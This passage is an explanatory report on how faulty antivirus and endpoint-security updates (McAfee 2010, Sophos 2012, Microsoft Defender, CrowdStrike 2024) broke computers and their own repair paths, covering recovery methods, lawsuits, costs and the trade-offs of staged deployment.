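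A week after the attack, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, urged organizations to limit what each administrative role can do, use sign-in methods that resist phishing, and require a second administrator's approval for sensitive changes such as wiping devices. With the earlier figures, a second approval saves far more on orders that affect every machine than on orders that affect one. If two independent approvals each let through 1% of forgeries and 98% of genuine orders, together they let through only 0.01% of forgeries but block about 4% of genuine orders. For an order affecting one machine, with F at $10 million, the average cost falls only from $36,000 to about $32,000. For an order affecting every machine, with F at $1 billion, it falls from about $2 million to about $52,000. The gain is smaller if one intruder can trick both administrators in the same way.

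Waiting for a second approval is easier to justify when wiping devices than when stopping security software that is causing harm. Turning on troubleshooting mode through the portal can already take 15 minutes, and a malfunctioning program can do a lot of damage in that time. An organization could require two people to turn protection off permanently but let one person pause it briefly, with protection resuming automatically and the rest of the team alerted. An intruder with one stolen account could then also pause protection briefly, so the length of the pause has to depend on how quickly an attacker could exploit it.

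No arrangement of approvals helps when the console cannot reach a device. The machine may be offline, or the defender may have blocked the connection that carries orders. Either way, a second route over the same network fails along with the main one, so the cost table's assumption that the routes are independent no longer holds. The fallback has to work at the machine itself and require something that a remote intruder with administrator rights does not have, such as physical presence together with a recovery key stored elsewhere. It must also work without relying on the defender, since a program too damaged to connect may be too damaged to verify a key.

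## How can antivirus software destroy its own means of repair?

Antivirus software can block or delete almost any file, because malware can hide almost anywhere. A faulty content update can make the software block or delete the files a repair depends on. In 2010 McAfee's product removed a part of Windows that computers needed to reach a network, and in 2012 Sophos's product blocked its own updater. Both vendors released a corrected update the same day, but many of the affected computers could not receive it.

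### McAfee, April 2010

At 6 a.m. Pacific time on April 21, 2010, McAfee released update 5958 to the rules its scanner used to recognize malware. *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* (Prince, 2010) reported that the update was meant to catch W32/Wecorl.a, a threat that attacks Windows system programs and embeds itself in memory. On computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the update also flagged uninfected copies of `svchost.exe`.

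Many Windows services (programs that run in the background) cannot run alone, so Windows starts a copy of `svchost.exe` and loads them into it. A scanner looking for a rogue service therefore has to examine `svchost.exe` too. According to BetaNews' *One very false positive*, McAfee's software quarantined the host program (moved it to where it could not run) instead of the service it had launched. Exempting the file from scanning would have been risky because malware often injects itself into this process, according to Krebs on Security (2010).

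Some services in `svchost.exe` let parts of Windows communicate with one another, and Windows XP shuts down when they fail. After the restart, the antivirus loaded the same faulty rule and the cycle repeated. Other services in `svchost.exe` handle networking, so a computer that stayed on could still lose its connection. In *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file*, Newton (2010) passed on to customers Microsoft's alert, which listed shutdowns, lost networking and blue-screen crashes.

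Organizations managed McAfee's software through a central console, ePolicy Orchestrator. Bruneau (2010) reported in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* that the console appeared to have spread the bad update faster, and that it could not undo the damage because the affected computers had lost their network connections.

ABC13's *McAfee issues manual fix* (2010) reproduces McAfee's repair instructions, which required a technician at each machine. The corrected update, 5959, stopped the false detection but did not restore the missing `svchost.exe`. A technician had to download a repair tool on a working computer, carry it to the broken one on a USB stick or disc, run it and restart. The tool looked for a spare copy of the file in two Windows folders and then in McAfee's quarantine. If it found no usable copy, the technician could take one from a healthy computer with the same version of Windows.

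McAfee also offered a small file that suppressed the faulty rule. To install it by hand on recent versions of the product, a technician first had to turn off Access Protection, McAfee's tamper protection. McAfee allowed someone at the computer to do this, so the repair did not require the console, which the machine could no longer reach.

Computers that still had `svchost.exe` were easier to repair. They kept restarting but could briefly reach the network during startup. One of Bruneau's readers used that time to have each computer copy the suppressing file from a server, which mostly worked. Bruneau also suggested Intel's vPro, a technology in some business PCs that lets technicians control them without a working copy of Windows. This is a form of out-of-band recovery, meaning repair by a route that does not depend on the failed software or on the system it has disabled, but only organizations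 that had already bought suitable computers could use it.

### How many computers McAfee's update broke

Barry McPherson, who ran McAfee's technical support, said the update had affected "less than one half of 1%" of the company's enterprise accounts. InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* contrasted that estimate with much more alarming reports. The head of Solera Networks, a computer forensics firm, told USA Today that one multinational had 50,000 PCs that kept restarting. The Associated Press reported that a third of Rhode Island's hospitals had stopped treating emergency patients without traumatic injuries, and Kentucky's state police had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars. *McAfee* (2010), an AFP report, also mentions universities among those affected and quotes an analyst who was at Intel's headquarters as laptops crashed around him.

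These reports do not contradict McPherson, because he was counting accounts, and a single account can cover tens of thousands of computers. McAfee refused to say how many machines were affected. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* mentions guesses as high as 300,000. That is half of 1% of the 60 million business users McAfee said it had, so the guess may just be McPherson's percentage applied to users instead of accounts.

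Solera's chief executive expected each repair to take about 30 minutes. At that rate, repairing the multinational's 50,000 PCs would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. Searching the web for a fix was also risky. *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach* (Prince, 2010) reported that the security company ESET found three malicious sites among the top ten results of one Google search about the incident.

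McPherson blamed a recent change to McAfee's test environment. 404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010) gives a fuller account, based on a meeting between a McAfee engineer and angry customers. An experienced colleague had altered the test environment to match a defense customer's systems, and nobody restored the standard version, so the tests missed the conflict with Service Pack 3. The engineer also said that McAfee could not quickly withdraw a bad update because it copied each one to many servers. A company spokesman had said on the day that McAfee quickly removed the file from all its download servers, but even a quick removal could not help customers whose own consoles were already distributing the update.

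### Sophos, September 2012

On September 19, 2012, Sophos's antivirus began reporting malware called Shh/Updater-B on its customers' Windows computers. The files it flagged were legitimate, and many belonged to programs that update themselves, including Sophos's own.

Sophos distributed the faulty rule for little more than an hour. Berkeley Lab, a research laboratory in California, noted that Sophos released it at 1:20 p.m. local time. That matches The Register's *Sophos antivirus classifies its own update kit as malware*, in which a British administrator's PCs started sending alerts at about 9:20 p.m. in Britain. Sophos's advisory, as copied in *Sophos False Positive Warning* (2012), dates the corrected file to 21:32 UTC, 72 minutes after the faulty rule's release. An earlier copy in AusCERT's *An issue has been identified in Sophos Anti-Virus* (2012) gives 18:48 UTC, but that is before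 the release, so the later time is more plausible.

The correction could fail at two points on its way to a computer. The first was Sophos Update Manager, a program that organizations ran to collect updates for all their machines. If its scanner already had the faulty rule, it could flag the incoming files and prevent the program from unpacking them. An administrator then had to delete the faulty rule file by hand and restart the antivirus service. The second was the updater on each computer, which might be unable to run because the antivirus had blocked it.

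Sophos's console could still send new settings to those computers. Sophos told administrators to use it either to exempt the company's own folders from scanning or to turn off on-access scanning, which checks files as programs open them. They could then order an update and reverse the change. Sophos also marked the wrongly flagged files as clean in its online database. Computers that used Live Protection, a service that looks files up in that database, were expected to stop flagging them without a new rule file.

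How much work remained depended on what an organization had told the antivirus to do with files it could not clean.

| Setting | What happened to a flagged file | What the repair required |
|---|---|---|
| Deny access (the default) | It stayed where it was, but programs could not use it | Exempt Sophos's folders or pause scanning, then update |
| Deny access and move | It went to a quarantine folder | Put each file back in its original location |
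| Delete | It was gone | Reinstall Sophos, and repair any other program that had lost files |

The damage in the last row could be serious. A commenter on Liston (2012), *Sophos detecting itself as SHH/Updater-B*, wrote from a medical facility that had set Sophos to move or delete suspect files. The antivirus had removed updaters for Adobe Flash, Java and other products from hundreds of PCs. It had also deleted a component of the electronic health records program, which then crashed on opening. The commenter called this a threat to patient safety. Reinstalling Sophos would restore only Sophos's own files.

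Accounts differ on whether the console could restore quarantined files. 404 Tech Support's *Sophos false positive quarantines itself with Shh/Updater-B detection* (2012) says it could. A corporate user told The Register that it could not, and that someone would have to visit every affected system to clear out the flagged items. The user's account fits better with *Sophos False Positive Warning*, which told customers to copy moved files back manually. Sophos also published a script for restoring files. In *Anybody been bitten by the Sophos Shh/Updater-B false positive?*, an administrator, delichty91, described running it across many computers with TEM, an IBM management tool. Setting this up took about a day and a half, but TEM did not depend on Sophos's updater and saved a great deal of manual work.

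People did some of the deleting. In a later discussion on Sophos's forum, Ben_1234's *Is anyone actually enabling Automatic Cleanup in their policies?*, an administrator named Christian recalled finding alerts from hundreds of computers in the morning. He set the exemptions within about ten minutes, and most of the machines recovered. Others did not, because local administrators had believed the false alerts and deleted every reported file, even on three or four servers. Until then, the default setting had kept those files recoverable.

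Ryerson Computing and Communications Services' *Update to the Sophos Anti-Virus issue* (2012) told staff and students at the Toronto university that some computers had still not recovered eight weeks after the fix. It recommended turning off on-access scanning, restoring the flagged files and reinstalling Sophos.

Sophos traced the error to an analyst who had coded a detection rule incorrectly. Its 12-step testing procedure should have caught the mistake, but iTnews' *Sophos pins anti-virus bug on human error* reports that reviewers missed it, someone misread the test results, and the test environments did not match customers' computers. This kind of mismatch contributed to both failures.

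### Why the two failures were so hard to repair

McAfee's failure was worse for an affected computer because it cut off nearly every means of correction. Without a network connection, the computer could not receive a stop command, a new setting or a replacement file. Sophos's failure damaged the update mechanism but usually left administrators able to change settings, which they could use to restore updates. Each program had permission to remove files needed for its own repair, and a mistaken rule was enough to make it do so. Neither was resisting its operators or trying to preserve itself.

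The damage was also large because every computer with the same rule and a vulnerable configuration failed in the same way. Suppose an organization has 10,000 computers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking per day, and each repair takes half an hour. If the faults are independent, about one computer breaks each day. If instead a shared update breaks all 10,000 at once, on average once in 10,000 days, the average amount of repair work is the same, but 5,000 hours of it arrive in a single morning. Ten technicians working eight hours a day would need more than 12 five-day weeks to finish.

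A failure that hits many computers at once can also disable the machines needed for repair. McAfee's instructions required a working computer to download the repair tool and perhaps a healthy machine from which to copy `svchost.exe`. An office where every PC had the same version of Windows and the same bad update might have neither. Organizations that tried new rules on a few computers first, an early form of staged deployment, were more likely to keep some healthy machines. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 caused a similar repair problem on millions of computers.

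### Responses that the software can undo

Blocking or quarantining a malicious file already stops it from running. Deleting it adds little immediate protection and makes a false positive much harder to correct. After the 2012 incident, Sophos said it would replace its "Delete" option with a recoverable quarantine, according to Softpedia's *Sophos Blames Update Incident on Error Made by Analyst, Other Factors*. *Manage Quarantined Files*, by the security company WatchGuard, says that its software never permanently deletes files from users' computers and automatically returns a quarantined file to its original place if the file turns out to be harmless.

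In January 2023 a faulty content update caused Microsoft Defender to delete shortcuts from the Start menu and taskbar of computers that had a particular protective rule switched on. Woodgate (2023) explained in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* that the corrected update did not restore them. Microsoft had to write a recovery script, which at first could recreate shortcuts for only some of the affected applications, and kept revising it for days.

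In the other case, Defender could reverse its own mistake. On April 30, 2026, an update made it treat two root certificates from the company DigiCert as malware. Windows uses root certificates to decide which websites and signed programs to trust. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Flags DigiCert Certificates as Malware*, reported that Microsoft had written the detection rule in response to a theft of DigiCert code-signing certificates and made it too broad. Defender quarantined the certificate entries, which put secure websites and software signature checks at risk. Hanspal (2026), in *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware*, told DigiCert's customers that updating Defender should restore the certificates automatically. By then, some organizations had mistaken the alerts for a real infection and rebuilt whole systems, much as Sophos's customers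 had deleted good files in 2012.

A quarantined copy of a file is not enough if nothing on the computer can restore it. Many of the McAfee machines had a good copy of `svchost.exe` in quarantine, but a person still had to repair them with a USB stick. Christian similarly argued on the Sophos forum that if the antivirus wrongly flags a critical system file, the machine will probably fail at startup whether the file is blocked, cleaned or deleted. The restore function can also be faulty. Broadcom's *After restoring the file, hash value get change* describes a flaw in the Linux version of its Symantec antivirus that could silently corrupt files as they went through quarantine. An organization that relies on quarantine should therefore test restoring files before it needs to.

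### Exempting critical files

An obvious remedy is to forbid the antivirus to act against its own updater and the files Windows needs to run. Both vendors promised steps toward this. McPherson promised additional tests for any McAfee update that affected critical system files, and the engineer who met customers said the company planned to whitelist such files through its cloud service, Artemis. Sophos said it would make its updating process more resilient and improve its products' self-protection. There is less evidence of what they built. About five and a half years after the Sophos incident, Christian wrote that system files were better protected from the antivirus, but he did not explain how.

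Exemptions can also help attackers avoid detection. One reader of Bruneau's report had excluded `svchost.exe` from scanning by name, so malware could have escaped detection by using that name, just as other programs had hidden themselves by using the Sony cloak's prefix. Exempting a folder carries the same risk if an intruder can write to it. In 2012, Sophos asked customers to exempt four of its folders, but only until their computers had updated.

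A narrower exemption would cover only exact copies of known files. The antivirus could compare a file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with a list of trusted hashes. If malware altered `svchost.exe` on disk, the hash would change and the exemption would no longer apply. The vendor would have to add new hashes whenever Windows or the antivirus changed, and a late or faulty list could cause another false positive. Hashes also would not reveal malware that injects itself into a running program, because the file on disk stays the same.

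For that kind of attack, the antivirus could raise an alarm about a critical program but leave it running until a person or a separate system confirmed the detection. In 2010 this would have kept McAfee's customers connected to the network and able to receive update 5959. However, a real infection in one of those programs would stay active while the antivirus waited for confirmation. Vendors could limit that risk by keeping the list of protected programs short, but a short list is more likely to omit something important. A list of critical files would also have missed the DigiCert certificates, because Windows stores them in the registry.

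## What caused the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, and why was it slow to undo?

On July 19, 2024, a faulty content update to Falcon, the security software made by CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, many of which then could not start. As with McAfee in 2010, the update kept computers from receiving the fix, but this time the failure disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency phone lines around the world. Falcon crashed Windows so soon after each restart that a repair sent over the network often could not arrive in time, though the software did not reject any command during the outage.

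### A detection rule with a missing input

Falcon is endpoint detection and response software, which monitors a computer for signs of an attack and blocks activity it classifies as hostile. Part of it is a kernel driver, so it can detect and stop activity anywhere on the machine. CrowdStrike updates Falcon's code by releasing new versions of the program. Between versions, it sends out channel files, which contain detection rules and similar data, several times a day, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), posted the day after the outage.

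CrowdStrike's fuller account, *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (August 6, 2024), traces the crash to a mistake in version 7.11, released that February. The new version could detect attacks that abuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. Each rule for detecting these attacks had to follow a template built into the program. The template defined 21 pieces of data, or inputs, that a rule could examine, but the code that gathered them supplied only 20.

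For five months the mismatch did no harm. Every rule based on the template had a wildcard, which matches any value, in its 21st field, so Falcon never had to look the value up. On July 19 CrowdStrike added two rules, in a file named Channel File 291, to catch malicious pipes recently seen in tools for controlling hacked computers. One of the rules gave a specific pattern for the 21st field.

Falcon kept the inputs as a list of 20 pointers, each holding the memory address of one piece of data. To apply the new rule, it fetched a 21st pointer from just past the end of the list. In the crash that CrowdStrike analyzed, the number stored there was not a valid address. Falcon checked only that the number was not zero, then tried to read from that address. It did not check whether the requested item was within the list. This test, called a bounds check, would have prevented the crash.

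If an ordinary program reads from an invalid address, Windows normally closes that program and keeps running. A kernel driver shares memory with the rest of the operating system, so Windows treats the same fault as a sign that anything might be damaged and stops the whole computer. Falcon applied the new rule the next time Windows notified it of named-pipe activity, which is routine, so affected computers soon crashed.

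### Why the checks missed it

CrowdStrike had several chances to notice the mismatch before July 19.

| Check | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Building the program | No step compared the inputs declared with the inputs supplied |
| Automated tests of the template (12 cases) | Every test rule had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test of the template | The test rule accepted any value |
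| Earlier rules sent to customers | They also had wildcards there |
| Content Validator, which checks channel files before release | It assumed that Falcon would supply 21 inputs |

The Content Validator approved the new rule because the rule matched the template's definition, which wrongly listed 21 inputs. The tool in which CrowdStrike's analysts wrote rules relied on the same definition, so the validator's check added little. Neither tool ran the rule in a working copy of Falcon, where the missing value would have mattered.

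CrowdStrike stress-tested the template with one rule when introducing it, but did not require the same test for each later rule. Delta Air Lines, which has sued the company, alleges that testing the July update on a single computer would have revealed the error. The root cause analysis makes this plausible, since an ordinary Windows machine running version 7.11 or later would probably have crashed at the next named-pipe notification. CrowdStrike has since begun testing every new rule.

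Microsoft's certification of Falcon's driver did not catch the error either. CrowdStrike submits each new version of the driver for extensive tests, but these use the channel files current at the time, so they don't cover a channel file written months later.

CrowdStrike also did not use staged deployment for these files. It released the update to all its customers at once, so it could not catch the fault on a small group of computers first. A software engineer writing in ;login:, the magazine of the computing association USENIX, notes that a gradual release would have left some customers exposed to new attacks for longer. A gradual release can also take hours to reveal a subtle fault, but one this severe usually shows within minutes. If the update had first gone to a random 1% of the computers that eventually crashed, about 85,000 would have failed before CrowdStrike could stop it, which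 would still have been a serious incident.

### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The replacement protected computers that had not yet downloaded the bad version. Computers that were off or disconnected throughout that time were unaffected, as were those running a version of CrowdStrike's software older than 7.11. The faulty file was released in the early afternoon in Sydney, where users were among the first to report trouble, and just after midnight in New York. Many office PCs in the Americas would have been off, but servers and other machines that run all night were exposed.

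The corrected file did much less for computers that had already crashed. CrowdStrike's driver loads early in startup to catch malware that runs before ordinary programs do. The faulty file was already on the hard drive, so after each restart the driver loaded it, applied the same rule and crashed Windows again. To fetch the corrected file, Falcon needed a network connection and enough time to finish the download before the next crash. Some computers downloaded it after one or more restarts, but many did not.

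Someone had to repair those computers by hand. The standard method was to start the machine in Safe Mode or in the Windows recovery environment, a small separate system for fixing a broken installation, then delete the file in CrowdStrike's folder whose name began with `C-00000291-` and restart. Safe Mode worked because Windows did not load Falcon's driver there, whereas it would have loaded Sony BMG's 2005 copy-protection drivers. For a virtual server in a data center, an administrator could attach its disk to a healthy server and delete the file from there.

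Disk encryption slowed the repair. Many organizations encrypt their computers' drives with BitLocker, a Windows feature that keeps a thief from reading or altering files. The same protection generally kept technicians from deleting the faulty file from the recovery environment without a 48-digit recovery key, which was different for each drive. Someone had to look up the right key and type it in, or read it over the phone to an employee at the machine. If an organization kept its keys on a Windows server that also ran Falcon, it might have to repair that server first.

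The engineer in ;login: argues that the lack of automatic recovery made the outage worse, as it does in most large outages. The engineer cites crash rejection, a technique in which a program stops using a new configuration that has made it crash. The internet company Akamai adopted it about 20 years earlier after a similar failure. Falcon's driver could have done this by writing a note to the disk before loading a new channel file, then erasing the note once the computer had run normally for a while. If the driver still found the note at the next startup, it would load the previous file instead. Computers could then have recovered without a network or a technician, although an attacker able to cause crashes might have used the same mechanism to block new rules.

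Most organizations recovered within days, and some took weeks. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* reports that 97% of affected devices were back in service by July 24. CrowdStrike said that on July 29 about 99% as many Windows computers were connected to it as before the update, and that this number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. Because the count includes computers that never crashed, the share of crashed computers still waiting for repair could have been higher than 1%. If Falcon ran on 25 million Windows computers, for example, 1% would be 250,000, or nearly 3% of the 8.5 million that crashed.

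### What customers could control

Customers could choose which version of the Falcon program to run, and cautious ones stayed a version or two behind the newest so that others would find the faults first. But as the engineer in ;login: notes, CrowdStrike by design sent content updates out immediately and gave local administrators no say in the timing. Customers running an older version of the program probably still had the flaw, which had been in every version since February.

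Channel File 291 determined which part of memory CrowdStrike's driver would read, and one new rule was enough to crash the operating system. CrowdStrike describes channel files as configuration data, not code or kernel drivers, which is technically correct but understates what the data could do. Because the file was data, Microsoft did not certify it, and customers' version settings did not apply to it.

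Security vendors have a reasonable case for sending detection rules quickly, because attackers change their methods and a rule that arrives a week late may be useless. Letting each local administrator delay the rules would also reopen the weakness that tamper protection is meant to close. After the outage, CrowdStrike let customers choose when and where new rules arrive.

Delta treats its lack of choice about the update as a legal wrong. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, the airline alleges that CrowdStrike installed the faulty update on Delta's computers without Delta's "knowledge or consent". The dispute is partly about who was the legitimate operator. Falcon was highly corrigible toward its vendor, whose changes it accepted within minutes, and much less so toward the customer who owned the computer and had to repair it. A system that accepts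 every change from one party can be as dangerous as one that resists change if that party makes a mistake and nobody else can delay the change.

### What the outage cost

The figure of 8.5 million computers is an estimate and a poor measure of harm, since a crashed airport server matters more than a crashed laptop. The usual financial estimate, $5.4 billion, is also limited. According to Gizmodo, it covers only the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, though news reports often present it as the total cost to affected companies. The figure therefore leaves out smaller firms, most public services and companies based in other countries.

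Delta's losses are the best documented, though the numbers come mostly from Delta. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Delta says it canceled 7,000 flights over five days, affecting about 1.3 million people. ITPro reports 5,000 canceled flights and says Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. If each reset took 15 minutes, that would be 10,000 hours of work, or 50 hours for each of 200 technicians. Delta puts its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, partly offset by $50 million saved on fuel. The net loss of $500 million would be more than 9% of the estimated loss for the whole Fortune 500.

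Insurance covered some losses, but part of United Airlines' claim was disputed. In July 2026, Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reported that seven of United's insurers had paid and that the airline was suing the eighth for its $5 million share. The insurer argues that third parties have already compensated United in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

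The financial estimates omit the harm to patients, which may be the most serious damage and for which nobody has a comparable figure. The engineer in ;login: thought it likely that the loss of hospital and emergency services had killed some people or left them with lasting injuries, but made that judgment soon after the outage, without a count of cases.

CrowdStrike itself lost $25 billion in market value over the 11 days after the outage as its share price fell 32%, according to Insurance Journal's *CrowdStrike Defeats Shareholder Lawsuit Over Huge Software Outage* (2026). Share prices reflect investors' expectations and can recover, so this loss differs from the cost of a canceled flight. The company's legal and other expenses from the incident were far smaller, totaling about $196 million after expected insurance payments when the figures in CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*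 and its report for the quarter ending April 30, 2026, are added together. That is less than 4% of the estimated cost to the Fortune 500, although it excludes the packages CrowdStrike offered to keep its customers.

### The lawsuits

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe rejected most of CrowdStrike's request to dismiss the case. Delta can try to prove gross negligence and computer trespass, according to KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*. The trespass claim rests on an allegation that CrowdStrike put an unauthorized backdoor into Delta's computers, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. KSL says a narrowed fraud claim also survived, but Jones, writing for The Register, says the judge removed the claims of intentional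 misrepresentation and fraud by omission.

Ellerbe's ruling did not find that CrowdStrike had been negligent. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim, a standard Ellerbe called "indulgent". She did note that CrowdStrike's president had publicly said the company did something "horribly wrong".

Delta claims about $500 million, while Michael Carlinsky, CrowdStrike's outside lawyer, told Jones that he expected any damages to be capped in the single-digit millions. CrowdStrike has also countersued, and argues that other airlines recovered faster than Delta. If so, some of Delta's losses may have come from its own systems or planning, which would reduce CrowdStrike's share of the blame without excusing the update. The US government also investigated Delta's troubles but has closed the investigation, according to iTnews' *US closes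 probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. In its report for the quarter to April 2026, CrowdStrike said that discovery, in which each side obtains evidence from the other, was still under way.

Investors led by Thomas DiNapoli, who oversees New York State's public pension fund, sued CrowdStrike, accusing it of misleading them about the quality of its software and testing. Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the suit on January 12, 2026, because the investors had not adequately alleged that executives had a motive to mislead them or were severely reckless about the truth of their statements, according to Bloomberg Government's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026). The investors neither amended their complaint nor appealed. In April, shareholders dropped a related federal suit against the company's leaders, according to Bloomberg Law's *CrowdStrike Shareholders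 Drop Board Suit Over Massive IT Outage* (2026).

Airline passengers also lost their suit. A federal court dismissed it in June 2025 because a US law on airline deregulation overrides state-law claims about airline services (CrowdStrike, 2025), and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in a one-word order in May 2026 (Fifth Circuit, 2026). Neither the investors' case nor the passengers' case settled whether CrowdStrike tested its update properly, because the first was decided on what executives had told the market and the second on which law applied. Delta's case is the main one in which a court may still examine the testing.

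### The dispute over blame

Delta and the investors blame CrowdStrike's testing and release process, and the company's own analysis largely supports them. Each of its six findings concerns something CrowdStrike could have done differently with existing methods, such as checking the number of inputs when it built the program and releasing rules in stages. CrowdStrike explains much less about why such a large company had not taken these steps.

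The engineer in ;login: suspects management, and asks whether CrowdStrike's staff had targets for the speed of updates and enough time and testers to do the work well. The engineer draws on Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, which argues that complex systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody could have foreseen. Perrow also held that most serious accidents come from mismanagement, thin resources and pressure to produce. The investors similarly alleged that CrowdStrike's leaders had put speed ahead of care to increase profits. Their securities fraud claim failed, but that does not show the allegation was untrue. It remains a conjecture without internal evidence, which Delta's lawsuit might bring out.

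Another explanation is the design of Windows, which lets an outside company's driver crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike makes a mild version of this argument, saying that security products need kernel access to see attacks and block them in time, and that Windows still needs significant work before such a product could do without a kernel driver. If Falcon had run in user mode, as ordinary programs do, the same invalid read would probably have crashed only Falcon, and Windows would have kept running and could have received the corrected file. The design of Windows explains the severity of the failure better than its cause, because a bounds check would have prevented the crash even in the kernel.

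Apple's macOS and Linux were unaffected that day because they do not use Channel File 291, so the outage does not prove that they are better designed. Linux machines can fail in a similar way. The ;login: article compares the outage with one in March 2023 at Datadog, a company that monitors other firms' computer systems. An automatic security update disabled many of Datadog's Linux machines within a short time, and they could not recover without extensive work by operators.

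The engineer in ;login: also blames compliance rules. Many organizations must show auditors or regulators that they protect their computers, and buying a product such as Falcon is an easy way to do so. Dividing a network into zones or limiting what each user may do can provide protection with less added complexity, but it is harder to prove that these measures were carried out properly. The rules therefore lead customers to a few large vendors and put another privileged program on every machine, so the engineer warns against responding to the outage with hasty new regulation. The argument about incentives is credible, but the engineer gives no data on how many customers bought Falcon to satisfy a rule, and those customers might have wanted such a product anyway.

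The last explanation is concentration, which overlaps with the one about compliance. When all the hospitals in a region depend on the same software, one bad update can close them together, and none can take the others' patients. The ;login: article suggests that neighboring hospitals might use different products, and that emergency phone services might justify a fully separate backup. A former employer of the author bought several kinds of network router so that no single fault could disable them all. Running two products costs more and requires staff who know both, which a small organization may not be able to manage. A region could still get much of the benefit if each hospital ran one product, as long as they didn't all choose the same one.

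These explanations are mostly compatible because they address different parts of the outage. CrowdStrike's process explains why a faulty rule was released, and the driver's place in the kernel explains why it could crash Windows. Concentration, perhaps encouraged by compliance rules, helps explain why so many essential services failed at once. The slow recovery had a further cause that none of the four quite covers. Falcon could be repaired automatically only if the computer stayed on, and Falcon kept crashing it.

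## What did vendors change after the outage, and what does it cost?

CrowdStrike published its fixes on August 6, 2024, 18 days after the outage. Most of them closed the gap that had let one bad rule crash Windows, and two changed how new rules reach customers. Microsoft then set release standards for other security vendors, built a way to repair computers that cannot start, and gave vendors a way to run their software outside the kernel. These changes usually slow protection or give another company power over the machine.

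### CrowdStrike's fixes

The root cause analysis from CrowdStrike matches each fault with a change. Some were already in place and others were due later that month.

| Fault in July 2024 | Change |
|---|---|
| Nothing compared the inputs a template declared with those Falcon supplied | The build tool has made that comparison since July 27 |
| Falcon read past the end of its list | Falcon's code has had a bounds check since July 25, with a hotfix for version 7.11 and later due by August 9 |
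| Test rules had wildcards in the 21st field | Automated tests try a specific pattern in every field of every template |
| The Content Validator trusted the template's definition | The validator rejects rules that use more fields than Falcon supplies (due by August 19) |
| Only a template's first rule went through a stress test | Every new rule goes through testing |
| Every customer received the rule at once | New rules go out in stages, and customers can delay them |

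Any one of the first five changes would probably have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike says the same failure can no longer happen. A future rule could still fail in other ways, such as using up a computer's memory or blocking a program a hospital needs. CrowdStrike hired two outside companies to look for more weaknesses in Falcon's code. The last change in the table is the most general because it limits the damage from faults nobody foresaw.

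The list does not include crash rejection, which would have let Falcon discard a new file after a crash. With only the listed changes, a computer that loaded a bad file would need as much outside help as in 2024.

### Staged deployment

Under the new system, a rule goes first to a small trial group, called a canary, and then to larger groups, called rings. After each step, CrowdStrike waits and collects data from the machines. If it finds crashes, a jump in false positives or poor performance, it withdraws the rule.

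If CrowdStrike had stopped the July 2024 release at a first group of 1%, about 85,000 computers would have failed. At 15 minutes each, repairing them would have taken about 21,000 hours instead of 2.1 million. With a first group of 0.01%, about 850 would have failed.

A group that small would miss rarer faults, though. If a rule crashes one computer in 10,000, a group of 850 has an 8% chance of including one that fails, while a group of 85,000 would include eight or nine. The mix of machines matters too. McAfee's 2010 update broke computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, so testing it first on a group without any of those would not have revealed the fault.

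Each stage also has to last longer than the vendor takes to notice a problem. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to replace the faulty file. If it had sent the file to 1% of the computers at once, to 10% after half an hour, to 50% after an hour and to the rest after 90 minutes, half of them, or 4.25 million, would have received it before the replacement was ready. With two hours between stages, only the first 1%, or 85,000, would have. Automatic monitoring can shorten the wait, but it has to count machines that stop reporting, because a computer that crashes at every startup may never send a report.

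### What a delay costs during an attack

Staging leaves most customers without a new rule until the early stages end. Intruders can do a lot in that time. In *ARTEX Intrusions*, Huntress, a company that sells managed security, describes tool-assisted break-ins with more than 270 commands in an hour.

Suppose a vendor sends out three updates a day and one in 10,000 would crash 8.5 million computers, which is about one such disaster every nine years. If a staged rollout stopped that update at 85,000 computers, it would prevent about 8.4 million crashes per 10,000 updates, or about 840 per update. By this rough estimate, staging is worthwhile as long as delaying an update does less harm than 840 crashes.

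Suppose an attack has reached 100 computers and that number doubles every hour. Suppose also that a new rule would stop the attack, and that each break-in does as much harm as ten crashes.

| Delay before the rule reaches everyone | Extra computers broken into | Equivalent number of crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 12 | 120 |
| 1 hour | 100 | 1,000 |
| 4 hours | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| 8 hours | 25,500 | 255,000 |

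The break-even delay is about 53 minutes. Even during this attack, a ten-minute trial is worthwhile if it is long enough to reveal the fault, as it probably would have been in July 2024. A four-hour delay does about 18 times as much harm as it prevents. The table's harm figures are somewhat too high, since the first groups get the rule early. A rule written in a hurry is also more likely to be faulty. If one in 1,000 such rules would cause a mass crash, the break-even delay rises to a little over three hours.

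Few updates target an attack that is doubling every hour. Delaying the others by several hours does little harm, so a vendor could release updates slowly by default and keep a faster schedule, still with a short trial, for emergencies.

### Customer control of content updates

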